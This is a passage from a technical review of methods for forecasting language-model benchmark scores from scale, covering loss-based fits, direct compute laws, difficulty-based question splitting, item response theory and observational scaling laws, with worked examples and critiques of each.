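The height of the rise, a, and its midpoint, m, appear only as a product, so a late, tall rise and an early, short one can produce nearly the same scores in weak models. For example, halving the height of the OLMo curve for MMLU and moving its midpoint from 0.62 to 0.76 changes the score at a loss of 1.4 only from 27.7% to 27.6%, but lowers the score at a loss of 0.5 from 73% to 55%.

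The invented point at zero loss avoids this problem by fixing the curve's height. The midpoint can then be estimated from the slight early improvement in scores, provided the improvement is large enough to measure and the curve has this shape. On the four tasks where scores improved only once loss fell to 2.2, there was no early improvement to measure.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, present FLP, a method that predicts pretraining loss from training compute (FLOP) and then task performance from loss. FLP accounts for this limit by fitting the score curve only to models that are already past the emergence point. Leaving out the models at chance keeps the flat stretch from distorting the fit, but it also means that FLP can't forecast when a score will start to climb, only how high it will go. Berti and colleagues report that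 its relative error is 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

### Fitting the score directly to compute

If errors in loss grow on the way to the score, one could leave loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a law with only two constants, for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters:

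−log Q = A / C^α

C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This has the same form as the task law for repeated sampling, with compute in place of parameters. It also shares the assumption that enough compute always leads to a perfect score. A longer version replaces A/C^α with separate terms for parameters and tokens, so the ratio between them can vary.

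The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then forecast the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. They compared the law with their own two-stage fits and with a "broken" power law, which has more constants and allows one bend.

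| Method | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 2.0% | 1.5 points |
| Broken power law | 2.7% | 2.0 points |
| Two stages, straight score curve | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| Two stages, S-shaped score curve | 6.4% | 4.7 points |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the weaker two-stage results to compounding errors. That is plausible, but the direct law's 2.0% average error in the comparison probably covers only some of the 12 benchmarks, because its mean relative error over all of them was 4.7%. Its largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

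Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two curves into one formula, it did worse on half the tasks, and on CommonsenseQA the fit was so poor that the forecast didn't change with model size. But they had only 16 finished models to fit the merged formula's seven constants, whereas the direct law has two constants and dozens of runs. The number of constants relative to the available data may matter more here than the number of stages. The direct law also hasn't been shown to predict as far ahead, since its lead is only 6.7, compared with the ladder's 80 and 200.

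The paper doesn't forecast scores on any task where every model used to fit the law was still at chance. Its benchmarks include GSM8K and two sets of programming problems, on which weak models solve almost nothing. But the researchers fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

An invented example shows why this was necessary. Suppose Q is 0.05 at 10²¹ FLOP and 0.20 at 10²² FLOP. The law then gives 0.42 at 10²³, so accuracy on a four-option test rises from 29% to 40% to 57%. At 10²⁰, the law gives 0.004, or an accuracy of 25.3%, which is only 0.3 points above the 25% expected from guessing. On 1,000 questions, luck in guessing moves the score by more than that. A model at 10²⁰ FLOP could easily score 24.5%, which would make Q negative and leave no logarithm to fit.

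Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task, and that fits to models trained with less compute can be brittle. So the direct law removes the loss threshold from the formula, but a forecaster still has to wait for the ability to emerge.

### The same text and the same tokenizer

All these methods assume that the large model is trained on the same mixture of text as the small ones and uses the same tokenizer. The tokenizer matters because loss is normally averaged per token. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 2.2 nats per token is 0.55 nats per byte. A model that predicts the text equally well but whose tokens average five bytes has a loss of 2.75 nats per token. Measuring loss per byte, as the OLMo ladder does, removes most of this difference.

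Differences in training text are harder to correct for. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiments with C4 web text in place of a mixture that included code and mathematics. Eight of the benchmarks still followed the law, but scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance at every budget up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, although the same compute had produced scores good enough to fit with the original mixture. Gadre and colleagues found that, for models trained on C4, even forecasts of the loss were often far off on computer code, although forecasts for German text were good.

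Some work tries to make predictions across different training data. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) trained 528 small models on six collections of text, and Krajewski and colleagues cite it as showing that losses on different datasets can be predicted from one another. An extension of FLP uses a series of smaller models and one 3-billion-parameter model trained on a single data mixture to forecast how models with 3 and 7 billion parameters would score if trained on other mixtures. Chen and colleagues report errors within 10% on most benchmarks.

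Neither approach shows that a threshold stays at the same loss when the text changes. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on a shared public text and correcting for vocabulary size. That would make the losses comparable, but a model trained on more mathematics might still begin to solve GSM8K at a higher loss on that text than a model trained on less.

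## Splitting a benchmark by question difficulty

Most of the fits described so far treat a benchmark as one number, the average over all its questions. That average can stay flat while the scores on different questions move in opposite directions. In this invented test, half the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Questions | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
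| Hard half | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first three scores in the bottom row are identical, so a forecaster who sees only that row has no reason to expect the fourth. But scores on the hard questions have already turned upward by scale 3, and a parabola through the first three of them gives 0.60 at scale 4. This predicts the rise, though it overshoots the actual score of 0.50.

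### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that real emergent tasks behave much like this example. They ran 56 public models, from families such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen, on multiple-choice tests and scored them with a variant of the Brier score that they call target-conditioned:

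TC Brier = −(1/K) × Σ (p − 1)²

K is the number of questions, and p is the probability the model gives the right option divided by the total probability it gives all the listed options. A perfect model scores 0, a model that is always confidently wrong scores −1, and a model that gives each of four options 25% scores −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this score does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

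The score follows accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on MMLU, 1.00 on a BIG-bench arithmetic task and 0.88 on Persian-QA, a BIG-bench set of questions in Persian. Without dividing by the total for the listed options, the correlations drop to 0.96, 0.93 and 0.60. The undivided score improves more smoothly with compute on arithmetic and Persian-QA, which would make it easier to extrapolate, but its weaker correlation with accuracy would make it harder to convert back into accuracy.

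Wu and Lo define a question's difficulty as its average TC Brier score over all the models below the emergence point. They sort the questions by difficulty and divide them into equal groups. On MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks, scores on the hardest groups followed a U as compute grew, first falling and then rising. Scores on the easiest groups followed an inverted U and then improved steadily, with the final rise starting near the emergence point. Before that point, the two trends roughly cancelled and the average stayed flat, and after it both groups improved.

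The pattern was less clear on a task about analogies, where the U was very mild and performance on the easiest group of questions had not turned upward by the emergence point. Wu and Lo also say they can't claim the pattern holds for every emergent task.

They offer an explanation for each curve. Hard questions may contain a distractor, which leads a somewhat better model to the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks where heat *doesn't* flow from, and a model that overlooks the negation picks an option that would be right without it. On average, the smaller models gave that option a probability of 29% and the right one 18%. But they also gave 29% to another wrong option, so the example is weak evidence that the negation misled them.

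For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls with size, rises when the network is just large enough to overfit, and then falls again. They did not test either explanation directly, and it is unclear why overfitting would hurt the easy questions in particular.

### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo turn the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich:

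1. Mark the emergence point on a plot of accuracy against compute, and keep only the models below it. The cut-offs were 3.2 × 10²² FLOP for MMLU, 6.3 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2.0 × 10²³ for Persian-QA.
2. Calculate each question's difficulty from those models and sort the questions into an easy, a medium and a hard third.
3. Fit the TC Brier score against the logarithm of compute, using a polynomial of degree 5 for the easy third and degree 2 for the hard third.
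4. Extend both curves to larger models and average them. The medium third drops out, because it behaves much like the average of the other two.
5. Fit a straight line from TC Brier score to accuracy on the same small models and use it to convert the forecast. Then shift the result so that its average over the small models equals their actual average accuracy.

Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich with a sigmoid fitted directly to the small models' accuracy. They show the results as plots, without error figures. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise. On arithmetic, the sigmoid gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo judge their method better on Persian-QA too. On the analogies task, their method overshot somewhat, while the sigmoid predicted a flat line.

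Part of this success comes from errors that cancel. On MMLU, the curve for easy questions was too high and the curve for hard questions was too low, so their average was close to the real scores. A simpler version, Hard-Lift, uses only the parabola for the hard questions, shifted up to match the average score at the cut-off. It predicted scores better than the sigmoid did on MMLU and Persian-QA, but worse on arithmetic.

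### How much the later results helped

Wu and Lo marked the emergence points by hand on plots that already included the larger models. A real forecaster wouldn't have those models' results, and so wouldn't know where the flat part of the curve ends. The fits also use every model up to the emergence point, so they predict the start of the rise only about one model ahead.

As a check, they repeated the forecasts with compute cut-offs 1.6 and 2.5 times lower. Most forecasts kept their shape. But on MMLU, the degree-5 polynomial version failed at the 1.6-fold lower cut-off and worked again at the 2.5-fold lower one, which suggests that a few models near the cut-off strongly influence the forecast.

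Wu and Lo also used the known results to choose their polynomials. They picked degree 5 for easy questions and degree 2 for hard ones to match the curves they had observed. They considered only odd degrees for the easy group and even degrees for the hard group, reasoning that both groups eventually improve. Even among these, degree 7 gave poor forecasts for the easy group, as did degrees 4 and 6 for the hard group. On Persian-QA, degree 3 was too flat for the easy group. A parabola that has turned upward keeps rising forever, past the highest possible score, so once scores on the hard questions form a U, the method always predicts improvement on them.

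A more serious problem arises when researchers group questions by the same outputs that they then fit the curves to. Suppose three models of increasing size, A, B and C, know nothing about a four-option test. A and C give every option a probability of 25%. On each question, B gives 70% to a random option and 10% to each of the others. B will give 70% to the right option on a quarter of the questions.

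| Questions | A's share on right option | B's share | C's share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarter where B guessed right | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The rest | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sorting the questions by their average score labels the ones B guessed correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". The easy questions then show an inverted U and the hard ones a U, although all the questions are equally difficult. The two trends cancel exactly because the overall average is flat, so any gain in one group must be matched by a loss in the other. A parabola through the hard group's shares of correct answers predicts 0.70 for the next model, which would be a false alarm.

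Something like this may have happened with the Pythia models. Wu and Lo illustrate the two shapes with twelve MMLU questions and the probabilities from three sizes of Pythia. The 160-million-parameter model gave its top option an average probability of 57%, compared with 44% for the 70-million model and 33% for the 1-billion model. The scores of the 160-million model, the most confident of the three, form the peaks and troughs. Wu and Lo selected these questions to show the pattern, so the full set might look different.

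Wu and Lo also grouped questions by accuracy instead of by Brier score. The inverted U remained, but the U on hard questions mostly disappeared, and accuracy on the hardest groups stayed near zero, well below the level expected from guessing. They attribute this to distractors. Selecting questions that the models happened to get wrong would have the same effect.

The same procedure produced no such curves on ARC, HellaSwag or a BIG-bench task about stories, where scores improve steadily with scale, which is some evidence that the curves are not purely an artefact of the sorting. But models have real knowledge of the questions on those tasks, so luck should affect the sorting less. A better check would be to sort the questions using half of the model families and plot the scores of the other half, which Wu and Lo do not report doing.

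U-shaped curves can have other causes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, average accuracy on a synthetic counting task fell and then rose as networks became wider, because the share of training runs that succeeded did the same. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout. Most public model families have only one run per size, so a forecaster using them could not tell whether a U-shaped curve came from this effect or from a distractor.

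Berti and colleagues describe a much larger survey by Sun and Wang (2025), which covered two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. On all twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, the survey found U-shaped or wave-like trends with size but no sharp jump. This suggests that scores across mixed public models often both rise and fall as size increases. It does not support the link with emergence, since the trends appeared without a sudden jump.

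### Clustering-On-Difficulty

A forecaster can use difficulty without assuming any U-shape. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance group questions whose pass rates change similarly with scale and fit one curve per group. This approach falls between fitting each question separately, as Hu and colleagues do, and fitting a single curve to all questions.

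Averaging over very different questions distorts the usual formula. Since the pass rate is exp(−loss), two questions with losses of 0.1 and 4.0 have an average pass rate of 46%, but the pass rate at their average loss, 2.05, is only 13%. With losses of 2.0 and 2.1, both calculations give 12.9%. A law derived from average loss is therefore accurate only for questions that resemble each other. Xu and colleagues present a theorem to this effect. (Its correction term uses the spread of the losses where their own lemma calls for the spread of the pass rates, but the formula they fit leaves that term out.)

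Their method, Clustering-On-Difficulty, works as follows:

1. Train a series of small models on the same mixture of text, with the amount of text growing in proportion to the compute per token.
2. Sample 100 answers to every question from each model, and do the same with the checkpoints just before and after it. The averaged pass rates, listed in order of model size, form the question's difficulty vector.
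3. Set aside the questions that no small model ever solves.
4. Cluster the remaining vectors with a modified version of MeanShift, an algorithm that finds dense regions and decides for itself how many clusters there are. The modification limits each cluster's radius and requires at least ten questions. Questions that fit nowhere are outliers.
5. Fit a curve to each cluster and discard those whose curve barely rises or has a very low ceiling.
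6. Extrapolate the remaining clusters, which make up the predictable subset, and average them by size.
7. Convert the subset's score into a score for the whole benchmark. The conversion is a smooth increasing curve through 0 and 100% that Xu and colleagues fit to the small models and to one large outside model, the anchor.

The curve for a cluster is

y(C) = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

where C is compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b set how the score rises, and c sets the ceiling. A cluster stays in the subset if a is above 1, b is above 0.1 and c is between 0 and 1. When guessing earns nothing, the limit on c means that the fitted curve must eventually exceed 37%.

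The sampling takes little compute compared with training. Xu and colleagues estimate that an evaluation of a million tokens adds 0.002% to the compute used to train the largest of their small models.

### The forecast for a 70-billion-parameter model

In a backtest, Xu and colleagues used eight small models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters to forecast the performance of a model with 70 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. The target used about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the eight. The table compares the forecast errors, in percentage points, with those of a single curve fitted directly to each benchmark.

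| Benchmark | Target's score | Error with anchor | Error without anchor | Error of single curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.6% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| MATH | 48.0% | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| BBH (hard BIG-bench tasks) | 81.7% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 80.7% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68.0% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| AGIEval (human exams) | 58.2% | 1.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
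| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 76.8% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 57.3% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Mean | | 1.55 | 2.65 | 3.10 |

The average error of 1.55 points in the paper's abstract depends on the anchor, Qwen2-72B, a public model from Alibaba that is about as large as the target. Without the anchor, Clustering-On-Difficulty's advantage over a single curve shrinks to less than half a point. Ignoring the small models and guessing that the target would match Qwen2-72B on every benchmark would have given an average error of 2.6 points, about the same as the method without the anchor.

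Nobody could have been sure beforehand that the two models would be so similar, and combining both kinds of information did give the best result. Adding the anchor to the single curve as one more data point lowered the mean error only from 3.10 to 3.08. The relation between the predictable subset and the rest of the benchmark seems to carry over from one model to another more than the trend with compute does. However, a developer training the largest model yet will have no anchor of the same size.

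The forecast is also sensitive to how the questions are clustered. Using ordinary MeanShift raised the mean error from 1.55 to 2.51 points, and using k-means, a standard method that needs the number of clusters in advance, raised it to 3.06. Keeping every cluster, including those with poorly behaved curves, raised it to 2.61. Small changes to the limits on a and b made almost no difference.

The terms for guessing and the ceiling matter too, as tests on three benchmarks showed:

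| Formula | BBH error | MATH error | MMLU-Pro error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| No guessing term | 11.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| No ceiling term | 4.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Neither term | 8.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

Without either term, the formula is the task law from repeated sampling, with compute in place of parameters. All these comparisons used the same target model as the main result, so a new target model would be a fairer test of the chosen settings.

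Xu and colleagues report two such tests. In the first, they reused the clusters to forecast the scores of a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters (32 billion here) for each token. The mean error over seven benchmarks was 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the single curve, but the error on MBPP was 8.1. In the second, they forecast the 70-billion-parameter model's scores after another round of training on high-quality text, and missed by 2.2 points on average and by 4.8 on TriviaQA.

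For the main test, the paper lists eight small models and states that the target's results were not used in the clustering, but its appendix describes difficulty vectors with nine entries. This could easily be a slip. If the extra entry came from the target, however, the clusters would be based partly on the results they were used to predict.

### Item response theory

Clustering treats similar questions as interchangeable. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead places all the questions on one scale of difficulty and all the models on the same scale of ability. In its usual form, the chance of a correct answer is

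P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If θ equals z, the model succeeds half the time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that an ability of 4 therefore means getting about half of the questions at difficulty 4 right, not most of them.

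Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, use this for forecasts across scale. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

θ = a × log C + b

A forecaster fits this line to small models, reads off the larger model's ability, and averages P over the questions. Suppose ability is −2 at 10²¹ FLOP and 0 at 10²² FLOP. For a question with difficulty 4 and discrimination 1, the success rates at those scales are 0.2% and 1.8%. Extending the line gives predicted success rates of 12% at 10²³ FLOP and 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP.

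Difficulty and discrimination have to be estimated from other models' answers. Truong and colleagues used the probability each model assigned to the right option, whereas the traditional method uses only whether the answer was right or wrong. In a simulation, they could recover the difficulties from two models this way, but needed at least 64 with right-or-wrong answers. Each new model then had to answer only 50 questions per benchmark.

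The method was tested on DataDecide, a public collection of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. The question difficulties came from models trained on five of the mixtures. For each pair of the other 20 mixtures, the task was to predict which would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. On MMLU and both parts of ARC, the method did about as well as the best two-stage fit through loss. It did better on four other benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA and PIQA.

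It found no useful trend on HellaSwag, BoolQ or WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues explain that the questions in these benchmarks are too similar in difficulty for the model's answers to reveal much about its ability. The test also measured ranking, so it doesn't show how far off the predicted scores were.

Another experiment is closer to predicting emergence. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability from easy questions only and used it to predict the curve for hard ones. For example, abilities measured on ARC-Easy predicted the curve for ARC Challenge well. But the method already had estimates of how difficult the hard questions were, taken from models trained on other data mixtures and presumably of every size up to the target's. So the experiment showed that ability transfers from easy to hard questions, but it did not show that the difficulty of hard questions can be estimated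 from easy ones.

If the formula gives each model a single ability and a question's discrimination is positive, the predicted success rate on that question can only rise with ability. The formula therefore can't produce Wu and Lo's U-shaped curves. If those curves are real, a single ability is not enough to describe models before the emergence point.

*CurveShift* (2026) tests whether a statistical model with one overall score per AI agent can reproduce the larger gains that newer agents seem to make on harder tasks. It largely can, partly because results on easy tasks are already close to their ceiling, though some change in the pattern remained after this correction. Forecasters who see hard questions improving faster than easy ones could apply the same check before concluding that a new ability is on its way.

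### Questions that no small model solves

| Method | What a forecaster needs | Treatment of questions that no small model solves |
|---|---|---|
| Slice-and-Sandwich | Option probabilities from many models close to the emergence point | Includes them if the probability of the right option follows a usable trend |
| Clustering-On-Difficulty | Several models trained by one recipe, at least 100 answers per question from each, and preferably a large anchor | Sets them aside and estimates them through the rest of the benchmark |
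| Item response theory | Question difficulties from earlier models and some answers from each new one | Includes them only if stronger models have already shown how hard they are |

Slice-and-Sandwich comes closest to forecasting an ability from models that fail completely, but only on multiple-choice tests, where a model that answers wrongly still assigns a probability to the right answer. Wu and Lo tried to extend it to unscrambling words, where the model has to write the answer. Token edit distance did not separate easy questions from hard ones. A similarity score based on a text encoder did separate them but had little relation to exact-match accuracy.

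Clustering-On-Difficulty has the opposite restriction, since Xu and colleagues leave out multiple-choice tests that are scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. They say they can't estimate when a question with no successes will start to be solvable. Such questions still affect the forecast through the final conversion, which assumes that they keep the same relation to the predictable subset in larger models. On MATH, where many hard questions fall outside the subset, using Qwen2-72B as the anchor cut the error from 4.0 points to 0.8, because it had already learned to solve some of them. Xu and colleagues also recommend question-by-question fits such as PassUntil when the target model has only about 10 billion parameters, because the smaller models used for the fit would fail on too many questions to cluster them well.

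Item response theory has the same limit. If every model fails a question and answers are scored only as right or wrong, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. In the invented example, models reach a 50% success rate on a question of difficulty 4 at 10²⁴ FLOP and on one of difficulty 8 at 10²⁶ FLOP. A model trained with 10²² FLOP would most likely fail all 20 attempts at either. Truong and colleagues note that, for this reason, their method works only on established benchmarks.

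Forecasters could use human performance to estimate a task's difficulty before any model succeeds at it. *CurveShift* cites evidence that difficulties estimated from model answers rise linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for a task. Forecasters could in principle use these times to place unsolved tasks on the same scale as solved ones. This would also avoid sorting questions by the model outputs being studied, but the relation might not hold for tasks much harder than those used to establish it.

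## Fitting one curve across many public models

Item response theory uses answers to individual questions to place every model on one scale of ability. A forecaster can do something similar with published scores on whole benchmarks. The main advantage is that developers have released hundreds of models, whereas one family usually has three to five sizes, too few to trace a rise that happens over a narrow range of compute.

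Pooling families is awkward because some get much more ability out of the same compute than others. Owen's 2024 paper *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* pooled them anyway, fitting curves to public models from different families with compute as the measure of scale. In its S-shaped form, such a curve is

score = σ(β log C + α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, keep the sigmoid but replace compute with a measure of ability based on each model's standard benchmark results. They call this an observational scaling law because it requires no training runs.

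### From eight benchmarks to three components

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval have appeared already. The other three are Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, XWinograd, a version of the same test in several languages, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

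Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores are largely redundant. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the scores, called components, that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of that variation, and the first three account for about 97%.

The first component is roughly an average of all eight scores. The second is high for models that are good at mathematics and code relative to their HellaSwag score, and the third depends mostly on HumanEval. With B for a model's benchmark scores and S for its three components, the law has three parts:

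S = γB

S ≈ θ log C + ν

score = σ(β · S + α)

The weights γ come from the principal component analysis and are the same for every model. The constants θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently each one turns compute into ability. The constants β and α belong to the task being predicted and are the same for all families. (The full version also allows a floor of up to 20% under the score, but most of the fits didn't need one.)

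The second line holds well for the first component. In each of the 12 families shown, a straight-line fit against log compute accounts for at least 94% of the component's variation. Multiplying compute by ten raises the component by 0.52 in Llama 2 but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family, so compute alone is a poor guide across families.

The other two components behave less regularly. The second falls as compute increases in Llama 2 and hardly changes in Falcon or Qwen1.5. The straight line explains almost none of the variation in those two families, but this would also happen if the trend were flat.

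### Llama-2-equivalent compute

The quantity inside the sigmoid, P = β · S + α, has no natural unit. Ruan and colleagues convert it into compute by asking how much a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well on the task. Within one family, P is a straight line in log compute, so they fit P = w log C + b to the Llama 2 models and solve for C:

log C̄ = (P − b) / w

C̄ is the model's Llama-2-equivalent compute. For two-digit multiplication, the published formula is

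P = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

with w = 2.22 and b = −4.45, using base-10 logarithms and compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.755 on XWinograd, which contributes 5.13, and 0.128 on HumanEval, which contributes 0.83. The other five benchmarks add 1.76, so P is −0.27 and the predicted score is σ(−0.27), or 43%. Its Llama-2-equivalent compute is 10^((−0.27 + 4.45)/2.22), or about 76 units, close to the 84 that Meta actually used.

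The same calculation for three other models gives these predictions:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | P | Predicted score | Llama-2-equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion | 7.1 × 10²² | −2.18 | 10% | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | −0.27 | 43% | 7.6 × 10²² |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.94 | 72% | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2.01 | 88% | 8.2 × 10²³ |

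OPT used almost as much training compute as the smaller Llama 2 but performs like a Llama 2 model trained with about a seventh as much. Phi-2, a Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, performs like a Llama 2 model trained with about 12 times its compute. That figure overstates Phi-2's efficiency because it excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

The formula also gives a separate emergence point for each model family. If "above chance" means a score of 10%, the ability emerges at about 10²² FLOP for the Llama 2 recipe and about 7 × 10²² FLOP for OPT.

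### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For the backtest, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models that used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then used it to predict the other 30. They chose four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

On the two arithmetic tasks, this cutoff included so many models with nearly perfect scores that the prediction became trivial. The researchers therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its value, 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to compute the components, since it also tests arithmetic. These changes made the test harder and therefore more convincing.

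The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error) for a curve based on compute alone and for laws with one to four components.

| Task | Compute alone | 1 component | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Persian-QA | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 60 | 13 | 22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 23 | 11 | 18 |

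With three components, the law predicts clearly better than compute alone on all four tasks. But Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because that number gave the best predictions, so the column somewhat overstates the law's accuracy. On subtraction, the law misses by 60 points with two components, and its success with three depends on the third, which accounts for only a small part of the variation between models.

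The fitted weights for subtraction are also strange. The largest, 34.27, is on XWinograd, a test of pronouns in several languages. If a model with a predicted subtraction score of 50% did five percentage points better on XWinograd and the same on everything else, its predicted score would rise to 85%. Presumably XWinograd scores correlate with something else that differs between the small models. A formula like this may be unreliable for a new model with an unusual mix of benchmark scores.

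Predictions for further tasks varied in accuracy. The typical error was 6 points on two-digit addition, 17 on three-digit addition and 31 on transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. Predictions from compute alone were worse on all three. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks don't cover the skill that transliteration needs.

The paper claims that the observational law still predicts arithmetic better than compute alone with the original, higher cutoff. Its plots show an exception for three-digit subtraction, where the observational law has an error of about 18 points, compared with 5 for compute alone.

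### Agents and chain-of-thought prompting

Developers of commercial models such as GPT-4 often keep their training compute secret, which rules out a curve based on compute. But they publish benchmark scores, so the observational law still applies. Ruan and colleagues used it on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. They held out the best-scoring tenth of the models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the law to the rest, all of which scored at least 10 points lower.

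The error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, which makes sense because the tasks often involve writing commands or code.

These are good results, but they come from only one or two held-out models per benchmark, so a single lucky prediction could have produced them. On AgentBoard, the error rises to 14 points with one component and to 13 with four. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead of a tenth, the predictions were too low and the error grew to about 8 points.

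The law can also predict how much a prompting technique will help. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the working, so the model writes out its own working before answering. Some researchers had argued that this only helps above a certain scale. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without the working and another to scores with it:

without: σ(1.09 log C̄ − 4.77)

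with: σ(2.04 log C̄ − 5.53)

For a Llama 2 model trained with 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the curves give 6% without chain of thought and 17% with it. With ten times the compute, they give 17% and 61%. The gain from chain of thought grows from about 10 points to 44, yet both curves are smooth. On the 30 held-out models, the typical error was 3 points without chain of thought and 7 with it, compared with 6 and 19 for predictions from compute alone.

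A researcher can test a new technique on only some of the 47 models. To choose them, Ruan and colleagues searched for the combination of families whose components best determine the fitted constants. Twelve models chosen this way gave an error of 11 points for chain-of-thought scores, compared with 23 points for 12 chosen at random.

### The predictions fixed in May 2024

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models, including Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model at the time. Few of the methods covered so far have been tested with predictions published in advance.

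The published errors appear to combine the new models with the original held-out ones. The first column of figures below is the original backtest, and the other two include the new models.

| Task | Three components, backtest only | Three components, with new models | Compute alone, with new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Persian-QA | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 11 | 25 |
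| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 10 | 35 |
| GSM8K, no working shown | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought with a vote over five answers | 7 | 8 | 21 |

If the new models account for the whole change, their typical error was between 6 and 9 points on every row. So the formulas still predicted fairly well, though on GSM8K without written working, the error on the new models was probably more than twice the error in the backtest. Ruan and colleagues call those predictions "a bit off".

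The formula the researchers fixed in advance turns benchmark scores into a task score. To predict how well Llama 3.1 405B would unscramble words, they needed its scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and the other benchmarks, and those scores existed only after Meta had trained the model. The successful test therefore shows that the relation between abilities stays fairly stable from one generation of models to the next, but not that anyone could have predicted in May what a model with a given amount of compute would be able to do.

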